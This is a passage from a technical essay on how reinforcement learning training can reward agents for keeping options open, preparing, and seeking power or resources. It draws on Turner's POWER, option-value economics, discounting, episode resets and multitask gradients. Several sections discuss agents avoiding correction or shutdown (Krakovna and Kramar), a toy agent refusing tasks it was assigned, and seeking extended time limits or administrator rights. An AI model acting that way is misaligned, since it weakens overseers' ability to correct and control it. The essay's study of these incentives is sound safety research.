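and a discount rate of (1 − q)γ. The second term works like a bonus for being in a state from which the assistant could do well on many tasks. If training often put an agent in this position, raising the average return would mean learning to act as if this bonus existed, although no developer wrote it into any task. The lower discount rate reflects the expected end of the waiting period. With γ = 0.99 and q = 0.1 it is 0.891, so the assistant plans its waiting over about 9 steps instead of 100.

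Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that shares its environment with people should not always maximise its own POWER, because it might prevent them from correcting it or move out of their reach. In the model, the agent gains nothing by avoiding learning the true reward function, since this knowledge never lowers the best return it can expect. The danger arises when an agent treats its present objective as final and sees correction as an obstacle to it.

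### Agents that work out the task for themselves

Real agents often pick up clues about the task as they act, instead of waiting for someone to announce it. The standard model for this is the Bayes-adaptive MDP, which Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, trace to work by Duff in 2002. Its states, called hyper-states, combine the ordinary state s with the agent's belief b, a probability distribution over whatever the agent does not know. The basic version assumes that the agent knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities, and it extends readily to unknown rewards. The best achievable return satisfies

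V(s, b) = max over actions of [expected reward under b + γ × expected V(s′, b′)],

where s′ is the next state and b′ is the belief after the agent updates it by Bayes' rule. An action can therefore pay off through the reward it brings now or through the information it brings for later. A policy that achieves this maximum is Bayes-optimal. Computing one exactly is rarely feasible, because the number of reachable hyper-states grows exponentially with the number of steps.

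A Bayes-optimal agent does at least as well as the best task-blind agent, since it could ignore its clues about the task. It cannot do better than an agent that knows the task from the start. The combined gain from investigating and keeping options open therefore cannot exceed the value of reward information.

*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes multi-task reinforcement learning, where the policy receives the true task as an input, from meta-reinforcement learning, where the policy has to adapt to a task it does not know. In the survey's simplest example, the goal lies somewhere on a circle around the agent's starting point. An agent that knows where the goal is walks straight to it, while one that doesn't spends most of its effort walking around the circle until it finds the goal.

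The second agent is searching, which is slightly different from keeping its options open. Searching is worthwhile only for facts that affect later returns. For example, a robot chef has to find the stove but doesn't need to study the decorations on the wall. A longer horizon makes searching more worthwhile because the agent has more time to use what it finds. Beck and colleagues point out that when time is short, an agent may do better to fall back on behaviour that all the tasks share.

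Keeping options open can be unnecessary when an agent can learn its task with little loss of reward. Suppose the agent in the four-room example can read a notice identifying its task before it moves, and reading it reduces the agent's reward by c. Its return is then 1 − c, which is better than the hub's 3/4 whenever c is below 1/4. On a task mix where asking a clarifying question reduces reward only slightly, asking and then committing would give a higher average return than keeping options open. Training would then reinforce gathering information, and the agent would give up the other options as soon as it had an answer.

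*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes an agent that must balance earning reward now, learning what the reward is, and preserving option value. The agent has to start acting before it has finished learning. For example, a household robot should be able to bake a cake without first finding out how to paint the walls.

An agent can preserve option value by comparing the best return still available after an action with the best return available after doing nothing. The action's impact is the average loss over the reward functions the agent considers possible, where gains count as zero. In the four-room example, moving to the hub loses a reward of 1 on one task in four, so its impact is 1/4, while entering L has an impact of 3/4. When choosing an action, the agent subtracts a multiple of this impact from the action's value.

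Earlier methods subtracted the penalty from the reward, which discouraged the agent from starting any plan that included a high-impact step. Krasheninnikov and colleagues instead want the agent to start such a plan, pause before the step that would destroy option value, and get more information about the reward. Here the developer wants the agent to keep options open because one of them may turn out to be what the user wanted.

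### Quasi-option value

Economists studied the same combination of conditions when they asked whether to develop wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered an irreversible development with uncertain benefits. A planner who leaves the land alone this year can still build next year, knowing more, but information that arrives after building comes too late to use. Even a planner who doesn't mind risk therefore has a reason to wait. Claude Henry made a similar argument in the same year.

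Economists call the gain quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

In the four-room example, the hub's quasi-option value is its value to an agent that will learn its task after moving, minus its value to one that won't. With equally frequent tasks, that is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. A positive quasi-option value doesn't always make the hub the better choice. If L accounts for 60% of the tasks, the hub is worth 0.40 to the first agent and 0.13 to the second, which gives a quasi-option value of 0.27, but the door is worth 0.60 to both.

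Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguishes this quantity from the value of information in the decision as a whole. When the probability of L is 60%, learning the task after the first move is worth nothing overall, because the agent should already have gone through the door.

In *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, Jones and Ostroy (1984) relate the value of flexibility to how much information an agent expects to receive. They apply the idea to the demand for money, a standard example of an instrumental resource. An agent that knows exactly what it must buy needs only enough money to buy it. Holding more makes sense only if the agent might later find another use for the money. So even when every task requires some money, the tasks do not necessarily reward accumulating it.

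Expecting better information later is usually a reason to be cautious about irreversible steps. Economists call this the irreversibility effect, and it has exceptions. The simplest models of land development allow only a choice between developing all the land and developing none, and Hanemann found that some conclusions about option value need modifying when any amount can be developed.

Expecting to learn more later can also give an agent reason to take an irreversible step, if that step creates the later choice. Suppose the agent loses 0.4 reward by entering the hub and can never recover it, and the four tasks are equally frequent. An agent that will never learn its task should avoid the hub, because it would average −0.15 there and 0.25 through the door. An agent that will learn its task after moving should enter the hub, because it expects 0.35 there. Acquiring a resource often has this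 form, since the agent uses up time or money now to have more choice later.

### How long it pays to wait

A third exception arises when the agent has to act to learn. It appears in *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva, 2026), which also examines how long an agent should delay committing. The paper's agent moves along a line with a reward at each end. It knows the size of one reward and estimates the other from noisy observations that arrive at set times. Waiting and moving are both penalized.

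In the numerical experiments, the optimal agent often delayed committing to a reward, especially when the two rewards were hard to tell apart and waiting carried little penalty. This held under two quite different models of how the agent moves. In one example, the known reward was 1. When the second observation raised the agent's estimate of the other reward to 1.90, it committed without waiting for a third. When the estimate stayed at 1.10, it waited for the third observation, although it had enough time to reach a reward before then.

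The gain from waiting shrinks with each observation. If the noise in every observation has standard deviation σ, then after j observations the next one can raise the expected size of the better reward by at most

σ / √(2πj(j + 1)).

Eventually this gain is too small to justify the wait, so the agent stops keeping its options open. Wang and colleagues prove that the agent can ignore all observations from that point on if waiting for one costs more than a fixed upper bound on the cost of reaching the chosen reward. In their example, σ is 0.5 and waiting for each observation costs 0.05. The second observation could add at most 0.14 and the ninth at most 0.024, and the optimal agent needs only the first eight.

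In another version, the observations become more accurate as the agent approaches the uncertain reward. The agent may then do best to move towards that reward even while it expects the known one to be larger, because a more accurate observation could reverse that estimate. But moving closer also means the agent has further to travel back to the known reward if the next observation is disappointing.

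### Prompts, hidden grading and later messages

The tasks used to train language models also differ in when the model learns what they require. By analogy, these models of decision-making help show where option value could arise in training.

When a prompt states the whole task, including what counts as success, the model is like an agent that knows its task before its first move. It may still install software or get access to a database because the task requires it, but the average return gives it no reason to preserve its ability to do other tasks. A developer could add thousands of fully specified tasks to the mix without creating any option value, although those tasks might still share useful resources.

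An ambiguous request resembles the Bayes-adaptive case because the model can look for clues or ask. Krasheninnikov and colleagues give the example of an assistant booking a flight for Alice, who says she wants the shortest flight but has usually preferred cheaper ones. The choices are nine hours for $1, five hours for $2, two hours for $6, and one hour for $9. One reading of her wishes gives an hour nine times the weight of a dollar, which makes the one-hour flight the best choice, while the other reverses the weights and makes the nine-hour flight best.

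If the assistant considers the two readings equally likely and has to book immediately, it should maximise the mean reward, which weights hours and dollars equally. It then books the five-hour flight, which is not the best choice on either reading. This choice scores −35 on average. If the assistant knew which reading was right, it would average −18, so asking Alice is worth up to 17 points. A refundable ticket would keep the choice open, but the assistant should pay extra for one only if it expects to learn more before the refund expires.

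Hidden grading resembles the task-blind case when the model learns its score only after the episode ends. Over many episodes, training can teach the model how common each kind of grading is, but not which kind applies this time. The model therefore does best by giving the answer with the highest mean score across the likely graders, since it has no later choice to keep open. For a programming task, this might mean handling unusual inputs that the request didn't mention. If the model could discover the grading rule during the episode, it would have an incentive to look for it, because knowing the rule could help it score higher. The same incentive would recur on every task with hidden grading, so a mix of such tasks could reinforce a general habit of finding out how the work will be scored.

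A user's later messages come closest to the delayed reveal of the task that Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli describe. Suppose a user asks an assistant to tidy a folder and, two messages later, wants an old file from it. The assistant can provide the file if it archived the old files, but not if it deleted them. If the reward depends on the whole conversation, archiving has the higher average return, even though the first message gave no reason to prefer it. That advantage disappears if the developer scores each reply separately and gives no credit for what happens afterwards.

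## How episode length, discounting and resets limit the payoff

Like any other preparation, archiving files that a user might want later takes effort now for a possible future benefit. Whether that benefit comes soon enough to outweigh the effort depends on the discount rate, the episode length and what survives a reset.

### Preparation as an investment

Take the four-room example again, with equally frequent tasks and an agent that learns its task just after its first move. Until now, the agent lost nothing by taking the longer route through the hub. Suppose instead that it reaches L in one step and X, Y or Z in two, and that each step multiplies the reward by the discount rate γ. The door is then worth γ/4 and the hub 3γ²/4. The hub is better when

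3γ²/4 > γ/4, which means γ > 1/3.

The threshold is low because going to the hub triples the chance of success and delays the reward by only one step. If the hub route takes k extra steps, the condition becomes γᵏ > 1/3. The hub is worth up to 10 extra steps at γ = 0.9 and up to 109 at γ = 0.99.

Discounting shrinks the reward gradually as delay grows, whereas a time limit leaves the reward unchanged if the agent reaches it in time and removes all of it otherwise. In a one-step episode, an agent that goes to the hub never reaches a room, so the door is better at any discount rate above 0. If the episode lasts two steps and γ is 1, the extra step doesn't reduce the reward.

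The same arithmetic applies to resources. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step, but could spend k steps earning nothing to get a tool that doubles this rate. Over an undiscounted episode of T steps, it earns T without the tool and 2(T − k) with it, so getting the tool increases total reward only if T is greater than 2k. If the tool takes 10 steps to get, the episode must be longer than 20 steps. If the episode never ends but the agent discounts reward by a factor of γ per step, the condition for the same tool is γ¹⁰ > 1/2, or γ above about 0.93.

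### Discount rates from 0 to 1

Turner and colleagues point out that when the discount rate γ is 0, an optimal policy moves to whichever next state has the highest reward. In their eight-state environment with uniform random rewards, each of the three first moves is then optimal a third of the time. Going right was optimal 47% of the time when γ was close to 1, but it loses this advantage at 0 because the options further on no longer count.

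When the discount rate γ is 1, a relabelled-copy condition like that of Theorem 6.13 ranks states by POWER for most reward distributions, regardless of how long it takes to reach the long-run patterns. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously with γ, so if one state has strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1, it still does at discount rates close enough to 1. How close the rate must be depends on the environment, since options that take longer to reach require a more patient agent.

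Another of their results limits how much POWER an agent can gain or lose through a step it can reverse. Suppose all rewards lie between b and c, and the agent can move from state s to state s′, or back, in one step with certainty. Then the two states differ in POWER by at most

(c − b)(1 − γ).

To see why, suppose s has more POWER. An agent in s′ can move to s, so it gives up at most one step's worth of reward:

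POWER(s′) ≥ (1 − γ)b + γ POWER(s).

Rearranging gives POWER(s) − POWER(s′) ≤ (1 − γ)(POWER(s) − b). Since POWER(s) cannot exceed c, the difference is at most (1 − γ)(c − b). With rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99.

A patient agent therefore gains little by doing early what it can do in a single step at any time. If it can always log in to a database when a task requires it, logging in early adds almost nothing. Larger differences in POWER come from steps the agent cannot undo, or can undo only slowly.

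Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, connect the discount rate to shutdown. Their agent has learned a goal that fits its behaviour in training, and in an unfamiliar situation it can shut down or carry on. In their model, the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once, but it can return to some other states repeatedly. They count the agent's possible visits to such a state, giving later visits less weight. If this discounted count is above 1, swapping the two states' rewards turns any goal that favours shutdown into one that does not.

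If n states pass this test, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training favour avoiding shutdown. A higher γ lets more distant states pass. For a state that the agent can stay in, γ must be above about 0.82 if the agent reaches it on its tenth step, and above about 0.97 if it does so on its hundredth.

The result assumes that training picks evenly among all the goals that fit, so it is open to Thorstad's objection to counting permutations. It also assumes that the agent cannot return from the new situation to any state it visited in training. The dependence on the discount rate is more believable than the exact fraction, because staying active is worth more to an agent that gives more weight to what it could do later.

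### A sequence of tasks without resets

In the examples so far, the agent starts each task afresh. Suppose instead that it receives one task after another in the same four rooms without being returned to the start. It learns each task before it moves, and the four tasks remain equally frequent. It can leave X, Y and Z but not L. Once in L, it earns 1 on every later L task and nothing on the others. Each task counts d times as much as the one before it.

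When an L task arrives, the agent can enter L, earn 1 and then average 1/4 on each later task. This is worth

1 + (d + d² + d³ + …)/4 = 1 + d/(4(1 − d)).

Or it can refuse this task and all later L tasks. It earns nothing now but averages 3/4 on each later task, which is worth

3d/(4(1 − d)).

Refusing is better when

3d/(4(1 − d)) > 1 + d/(4(1 − d)).

Multiplying both sides by 4(1 − d) gives 3d > 4 − 4d + d, so 6d > 4 and d > 2/3. At d = 0.9, refusing is worth 6.75 and entering L is worth 3.25. At d = 0.5, the values are 0.75 and 1.25, so the agent should do what it was asked.

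This agent knows exactly what the current task requires and can do it, but it refuses because it doesn't know which tasks will come next. In the previous section, a fully specified prompt left no option value to preserve, but that conclusion depended on there being no later tasks.

If L tasks have frequency p, the same algebra gives a threshold of d > 1/(2(1 − p)). The threshold is 0.83 at p = 0.4, and once half the tasks reward L, refusing is never better than accepting. If the agent knows when the sequence will end and does not discount, it should refuse an L task unless it is one of the last two tasks in the sequence.

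With resets restored, the agent returns to the start after each task, so entering L doesn't affect its prospects on later tasks. Refusing to enter L therefore loses 1 and gains nothing. If the agent instead returns to the start with probability r after each task, d(1 − r) replaces d. At d = 0.9, entering L becomes the better choice when resets follow slightly more than a quarter of the tasks.

The calculation also assumes that reward from later tasks counts towards the decision to refuse. If the developer updates the policy on each task's score separately, refusing an L task scores 0 and accepting it scores 1, so training favours accepting even if nothing is ever reset.

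### Time limits that are not the end of the objective

An agent trained in short episodes can still learn to plan for the long term. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes tasks that really end at the time limit from tasks where the limit only gives the agent more varied experience.

If the limit is real, the agent needs to know how much time is left. In one of their examples, the agent can wait for no reward or jump into a trap, which pays 1 on entry and then −1 at every step. The best policy is to wait until the last moment and jump, but an agent that cannot tell the time does best by never jumping. A simulated one-legged robot that had to travel as far as possible before the limit behaved similarly. Given the remaining time as an input, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, because staying upright no longer had any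 use.

If the limit is artificial, they recommend what they call partial-episode bootstrapping. Many algorithms learn an estimate of each state's value, and update it after every step towards a target:

- the reward alone, if the task itself has ended;
- the reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state, in every other case, including when time has run out.

The agent then learns as if the task continued. An agent trained this way in a small grid, with rewards of 50 and 20 in different corners, learned to head for the larger reward even though its episodes lasted only three steps. The one-legged robot trained in episodes of 200 steps and then hopped for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) later confirmed that the method significantly improved training on other simulated walking robots.

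Such a method can reward preparation even if the benefits arrive after the cut-off. Many current methods for language models, however, have no value estimate to extend. *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), for example, runs several attempts at the same task and compares their final scores, so the update depends only on what the evaluator can score when an attempt stops.

Robotics researchers have also studied learning without resets, because resets usually require someone to put the robot and its objects back after every attempt. One approach is to train a second policy that returns the robot to its starting position. Another is to have the agent estimate which actions it could undo and avoid the rest. An agent trained this way would stay out of L whatever the value of d, because its developers directly gave it a preference for reversible actions.

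### Incentives that reach across episodes

Setting the discount rate to 0 should remove any incentive to give up reward now for more later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether it does in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Their agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect in a game against its own previous choice. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1. An agent with a discount rate above 1/2 should therefore cooperate, and one with a discount rate of 0 should defect.

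With ordinary training at a discount rate of 0, the agents almost never learned to cooperate. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many agents side by side and periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With this loop, agents in large populations often cooperated, although the rewards and discount rate had not changed. One likely reason is that the outer loop compared agents after several steps, by which time cooperators had begun to benefit from their earlier choices.

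One control experiment replaced the outer loop with one that maximised total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation then appeared only when T was greater than 1. Another control had no outer loop and used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. In three of five runs, the agent still cooperated about 80–90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its previous choice, so cooperating tended to coincide with the higher reward that earlier cooperation had produced.

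The proposed remedy was to rotate the agents through separate copies of the environment, so that one agent's investment benefited another. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, though cooperation still reached 20% in some small populations. Rotation did not work in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had made the recommender accurate sooner but had also changed the simulated users' interests faster and further.

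These environments are tiny, and the researchers designed them to reward investing, so the experiments don't show how often such incentives arise in practice. They do show that an agent's horizon depends on more than the discount rate in the training objective. A developer who trains several models on short episodes and keeps the one that performs best over a month of use would be adding an outer loop of this kind.

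More recent research creates incentives across episodes on purpose. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave a language model up to three attempts at each task, stopping when it succeeded. Every attempt began from the same state, but the model could read a record of its earlier attempts and its own written reflections on them. Its return was

(reward in this attempt) + δ × (reward in the next) + δ² × (reward in the one after),

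with δ set to 0.6 by default. (They also allow for ordinary discounting within each attempt.)

For example, suppose the discount factor is 0.6 per attempt and a guess succeeds 30% of the time, but the model could use the first attempt to find the answer and then succeed on the second. Guessing up to three times is worth 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.7² × 0.36 × 0.3, or about 0.48. Investigating first is worth 0.6. If training counted only the first attempt, investigating would be worth nothing.

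Jiang and colleagues compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same number of attempts per update. Its success rates were 11 percentage points higher on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 14 on MineSweeper and 19 on a simulated online shop. *MAGE* (2026) also carries memory through a series of episodes, but trains on the reward from the last one, so the earlier episodes matter only for what the agent can learn from them.

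The environment still resets between attempts in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, so the model can carry over only information, not money or access. Training rewards each written reflection according to how well the next attempt goes, which gives the model a reason to write notes that will be useful after the current episode ends.

### How long training episodes are now

The episodes used to train language models have become much longer. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes the older practice of training on human preferences as a one-step problem in which the model receives a prompt, writes one response and gets a score. This matches the one-step episode in which the hub never helps, unless the response itself contains preparatory steps.

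Agent training now allows tens or hundreds of turns. A turn is usually one model output followed by a result from the environment. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) trains agents to repair software, *QUEST* (2026) trains agents for long research questions, and *ThunderSync* (2026) presents a way to speed up agent training. The table compares their limits with those of QwenGyre, a system for training on very long software projects.

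| Source | Turns per training episode | Tokens per training episode | Use after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* | Up to 60 | Up to 65,536 in context | Up to 150 turns and 131,072 tokens |
| *QUEST* | Up to 100 | Over 200,000 in some episodes | Over 200 turns |
| *ThunderSync* | Up to 300 | Up to 16,384 generated and 131,072 in context | Same limits |
| Wang and colleagues (QwenGyre) | Hundreds | About 700,000 processed | Not specified |

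Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes. The token figures are not directly comparable, because QwenGyre's count includes text that the model rereads at each call. QwenGyre's episodes can last hours.

The shorter limits are partly meant to save compute. *Training the Whole Agent* caps its training episodes because each update needs several attempts at every task. Its agents get more than twice as many turns in evaluation, and QUEST's agents also work for longer than they did in training. A cap on training episodes therefore limits which preparations training can reward, but the finished agent can still act for longer.

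Delay within an episode often doesn't reduce the reward. According to *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), developers who train on automatically checkable tasks typically set γ to 1 and give reward only at the end. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) likewise gives a single reward when the interaction finishes. Under these rules, going to the hub is better in the four-room example whenever both steps fit into the episode.

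If the developer adds a length penalty that subtracts c from the reward for each step, the hub is worth 3/4 − 2c and the door 1/4 − c, so the hub remains better as long as c is below 1/2. A real task may take hundreds of steps, and preparation may raise the chance of success by only a few percentage points, so a much smaller penalty could discourage preparation.

### When time is the scarce resource

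Without a length penalty, the main drawback of preparation is that it uses up turns. Suppose an agent has 60 turns and can use 10 of them to build a tool that saves 30. On a task that would otherwise take 40 turns, the tool adds nothing to the reward, because the agent would have finished anyway. On a task that would otherwise take 70, the tool lets the agent finish within the limit. But if the tool saves only three turns on a task that would take 55, building it brings the total to 62 and the agent fails. Preparation therefore raises the reward when it saves more turns than it uses and the task would otherwise run over the limit, or when it makes a correct result more likely.

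Nearly every task uses time, and under a tight time limit it may be the only instrumental resource that an agent is consistently rewarded for saving. An agent trained under such a limit might learn to take the shortest route and skip any preparation it does not immediately need, which is almost the opposite of accumulating resources.

A cap on total tokens can limit an episode more tightly than the cap on turns. ThunderSync allows 300 turns of up to 1,024 generated tokens each, but only 16,384 generated tokens in total, including the model's reasoning. An agent that used its full allowance every turn would run out after 16 turns. To use all 300 turns, it would have to average fewer than 55 tokens per turn.

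An agent can also run out of space in its context, the text that the model can take into account at once. *ECHO* (2026) notes that useful observations may be spread over many turns and not fit in the context. The software that runs QwenGyre's agents summarises old history when the context fills up, and lets an agent hand parts of a task to sub-agents with separate contexts. If training lets the agent decide when to delegate, delegation could become useful on many tasks, because it gives the agent more room to work. Getting a time limit extended would similarly help on any task the agent could not otherwise finish.

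How a developer scores unfinished work also affects the incentive. If every attempt that runs out of time scores 0, an agent that prepares for too long gets no reward. QwenGyre's evaluator instead gives credit for partial progress where it can assess it, so an agent that prepares for slightly too long may lose only part of its reward. Longer episodes reduce the risk further, because ten turns of preparation take up a sixth of a 60-turn episode but only a thirtieth of a 300-turn one.

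### What can outlast an episode

In *Training the Whole Agent*, the agent submits its changes as a patch, which the developers apply to a fresh copy of the software before testing it. A background process or a saved password would not reach that copy. Either can still help the agent during the episode, but not on the next task.

In other setups, more persists after an episode ends. *From Memory to Skills* (2026) describes an agent that works through a sequence of tasks and draws on a library of stored skills. An agent may also change an outside service that the reset does not restore, or leave files on a shared machine where other agents can build on them.

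Whether training reinforces leaving behind work that helps with later tasks depends on which rewards the developer counts. Suppose an agent spends five turns writing a library entry that saves ten turns on each of the next 20 tasks. If the developer adds up reward over the whole sequence, the later savings can easily outweigh the five turns spent. If the developer scores each task separately, the episode that produced the entry gets no credit for those savings, and may score lower because the agent had five fewer turns for the task at hand.

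## From average payoff to what training reinforces

The calculations so far compare the returns of finished policies, but training adjusts one network's parameters a little at a time. An adjustment that helps on one task can change what the network does on every other task, including tasks it wasn't trained on.

### One shared number and four task numbers

In this version of the four-room example, the four tasks are equally frequent and the agent knows its task before it moves. It earns 1 if its first move is right for the task and 0 if not. The hub is right for X, Y and Z, and the door is right for L.

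Let the agent's preference for the hub on task i be a + bᵢ, where a is the same on every task and bᵢ applies only to task i. The agent goes to the hub with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−a − bᵢ)).

This is a simplified version of a common design. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (2026) describes a network that receives a task identifier, a row of inputs with a 1 for the current task and a 0 for every other. In a single-layer network, the weight on task i's input would act as bᵢ and the constant term as a.

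All five numbers start at zero, so the agent first chooses the hub half the time. The gradient is the rate at which the average return rises as each number grows. At the start, raising a preference slightly raises the probability of the hub by a quarter as much, and each task makes up a quarter of the average. Each task therefore pulls on its own number with a strength of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. X, Y and Z pull towards the hub, and L pulls away from it. All four tasks also pull on the shared number, so its gradient is

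3/16 − 1/16 = 1/8

towards the hub. The shared number starts out moving twice as fast as any of the others. On task L it more than cancels the task's own correction, so training makes the agent worse at L before making it better. The table shows what happens if training follows the exact gradient in very small steps.

| Stage of training | Chance of the hub on X, Y and Z | Chance of the hub on L | Chance of the hub on a new task |
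|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Worst point on L | 80% | 58% | 71% |
| 99% correct on L | Over 99% | 1% | 91% |

By the last row, the agent does the right thing on every task it knows. The shared number is about 2.4, the numbers for X, Y and Z are about 3.1 each, and the number for L is about −6.9. On a fifth task, whose own number is still zero, only the shared number affects its choice, so the agent goes to the hub about nine times in ten.

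The policy leans towards the hub because of how it stores what it has learned. It could earn the same average return without this lean. An agent that knows its task gains nothing by keeping its options open, and a policy with a shared number of zero and four large task numbers would score just as well.

The lean toward the hub can help the agent. If new tasks favour the hub three times in four, as the old ones did, the agent's first move is right about 70% of the time, against 50% without the lean. The lean does harm when the new tasks differ from the old ones, or when going to the hub has a drawback that the training scores left out.

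### What removes the lean

Adding two more tasks that favour the door would remove the lean. With three equally frequent tasks on each side, the pulls on the shared number cancel at every step, and it stays at zero. Training on L more often is less reliable. If L made up half of all episodes, the shared number's gradient would start at zero, but the agent would learn L sooner than the other tasks, and its remaining errors on X, Y and Z would pull the shared number towards the hub.

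A policy with no shared number has no lean either, but then nothing it learns on one task helps with the next.

Developers often keep a network's weights small by penalising the sum of their squares, but here that penalty favours a policy with a lean. A policy could prefer the correct move by 1 on all four tasks with no shared number and task numbers of 1, 1, 1 and −1, whose squares add up to 4. It could do the same with a shared number of 0.4 and task numbers of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and −1.4, whose squares add up to 3.2, the lowest possible total.

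If the door is the right choice on the new task, further training on that task will correct the agent, though slowly at first. When the agent has a 91% chance of choosing the hub, the gradient is about a third of what it would be at 50%.

A language model reads a description of its task instead of an identifier, so on a new task it doesn't have to start from the shared number alone. If the description resembles L's, the network may carry over what it learned about L. The strength of the lean then depends on which tasks the network treats as similar, and the toy policy cannot represent this dependence.

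The size of each task's gradient also matters. If L gave a reward of 4 and the others 1, the shared number's first gradient would be 3/16 − 4/16 = −1/16, which points away from the hub. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (Wu, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) found that when language models were trained on several tasks at once, some tasks produced much larger gradients than others without improving more as a result. The usual training statistics, such as reward, did not explain the differences. So even with a complete list of tasks and their frequencies, a developer would not know which way training is moving the shared parts of a network.

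### Shared default policies

Some researchers deliberately build shared tendencies into their agents to speed up learning. In *Distral* (Teh, Bapst and colleagues, 2017), each task's policy adds a shared score for every action to a task-specific score, much as the toy policy does. The training objective also penalises each task's policy for departing from a shared policy. The penalty moves the shared policy towards the average of the task policies. In the four rooms, that average would choose the hub 75% of the time.

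Teh and colleagues tried the method in a grid of two rooms joined by a corridor, with the goal in a different random place for each task. The shared policy learned to keep moving along the corridor in whichever direction the agent was already going. No task rewarded being in the corridor, but crossing it was often necessary. Agents with the shared policy learned considerably faster than agents that learned each task separately.

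The benefit depended on how similar the tasks were. On eight mazes and on four navigation tasks in a 3D environment, the method learned faster and scored higher than ordinary multitask training. On eight laser-tag levels that differed more from one another, it was not significantly better than training a separate policy for each level.

A shared policy can also overfit to the tasks it was trained on. In *Minimum Description Length Control*, Moskovitz, Kao and colleagues (2023) therefore penalised the complexity of the shared policy, which they call the default policy. A second network, the control policy, chose the actions. They trained the agent in a grid of four connected rooms with goals in two of them, and then moved the goals to the other two. The default policy learned to ignore the input that showed the goal. Averaged over goals, the agent's position and last direction were better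 predictors of its next move, which was typically towards the nearest door. When the goals moved, this agent adapted faster than one with an unpenalised default policy, which had overfitted to the first set of goals.

Overfitting of this kind can stop an agent from learning a later task. In another experiment, they trained the unpenalised agent on several tasks with a pole on a cart, one after another. If it had just learned to balance an upright pole, it never learned to swing up a hanging one.

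Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, used the same design as a model of habits in the brain. They trained an agent to go to whichever of two goals a cue indicated, and the cue indicated one goal more often than the other. The complete agent went to the cued goal, but when they disabled the control network, the default policy ignored the cue and always went to the more frequent goal. Correct behaviour can therefore hide a habit, as it hides the lean in the toy policy.

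These experiments support the claim that training on many tasks can produce a tendency that does not depend on the task. They are weaker evidence that this happens in ordinary networks, because the researchers built the shared policy as a separate part and designed the training to fill it. The habits are also modest. An agent that heads for the nearest door has learned something about a building's layout but has not learned to accumulate anything.

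### General habits against local routines

An ordinary network could learn a general habit, a separate routine for each kind of task, or some of both. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives a reason to expect general habits. In this model, reinforcement learning changes how much patterns of computation influence an agent's actions. A pattern that applies in many contexts receives more updates in total than one that applies in few. Similarly, language models learn general regularities of text instead of memorising every passage.

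The same essay gives reasons to doubt it. If developers use only a handful of scoring methods, an agent could earn the maximum reward by learning a separate routine for each. Specialised routines may also be faster. But they do worse on unfamiliar tasks, so the case for general habits depends on training continuing to introduce new kinds of task.

*Physics of RL: Toy Scaling Laws for the Emergence of Reward* turns this competition into equations. Its subject is reasoning about how to get reward, but a footnote extends the treatment to other patterns that pay off on enough of the training tasks, such as power-seeking. On each attempt, the agent uses the general pattern with probability p. Its expected reward is then

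p × (average reward with the pattern) + (1 − p) × (average reward without it).

Training raises p as long as the pattern brings more reward than acting without it. But the agent also gets better at acting without the pattern, which can eliminate the difference in reward before the pattern has spread. In a single environment, either outcome is possible. Training on many environments favors the pattern if improvements in using it transfer between environments and improvements in routines specific to one environment do not. Above some number of environments, the pattern spreads even if it starts out rare, and the rarer it is at first, the higher that number is.

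The result depends on the general pattern earning more reward than the alternatives to begin with and transferring at least as well. Nobody has measured either quantity for resource-seeking. Any widely useful skill also gets the same advantage in the model, so a varied mix would favour arithmetic for the same reason it would favour getting administrator rights.

### Retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli ask instead how an agent's behaviour changes when someone changes its target. Let θ be whatever sets the target, such as a reward function, and let A and B be two sets of outcomes. A decision-making process is retargetable from A to B if a single permutation turns every θ that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A. If n different permutations do this and never produce the same result twice, then in every orbit at least n times as many values of θ favour B as favour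 A. This follows because each value that favours A has n counterparts that favour B, and no two values share a counterpart.

In their Pac-Man example, the player can die at once, reach a cherry or reach an apple, and the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Dying is best in two of the six possible orders, and one of the fruits is best in the other four. The agent doesn't have to be a perfect optimiser to meet the definition. An agent that picks an outcome at random also meets it, but one that always picks death does not.

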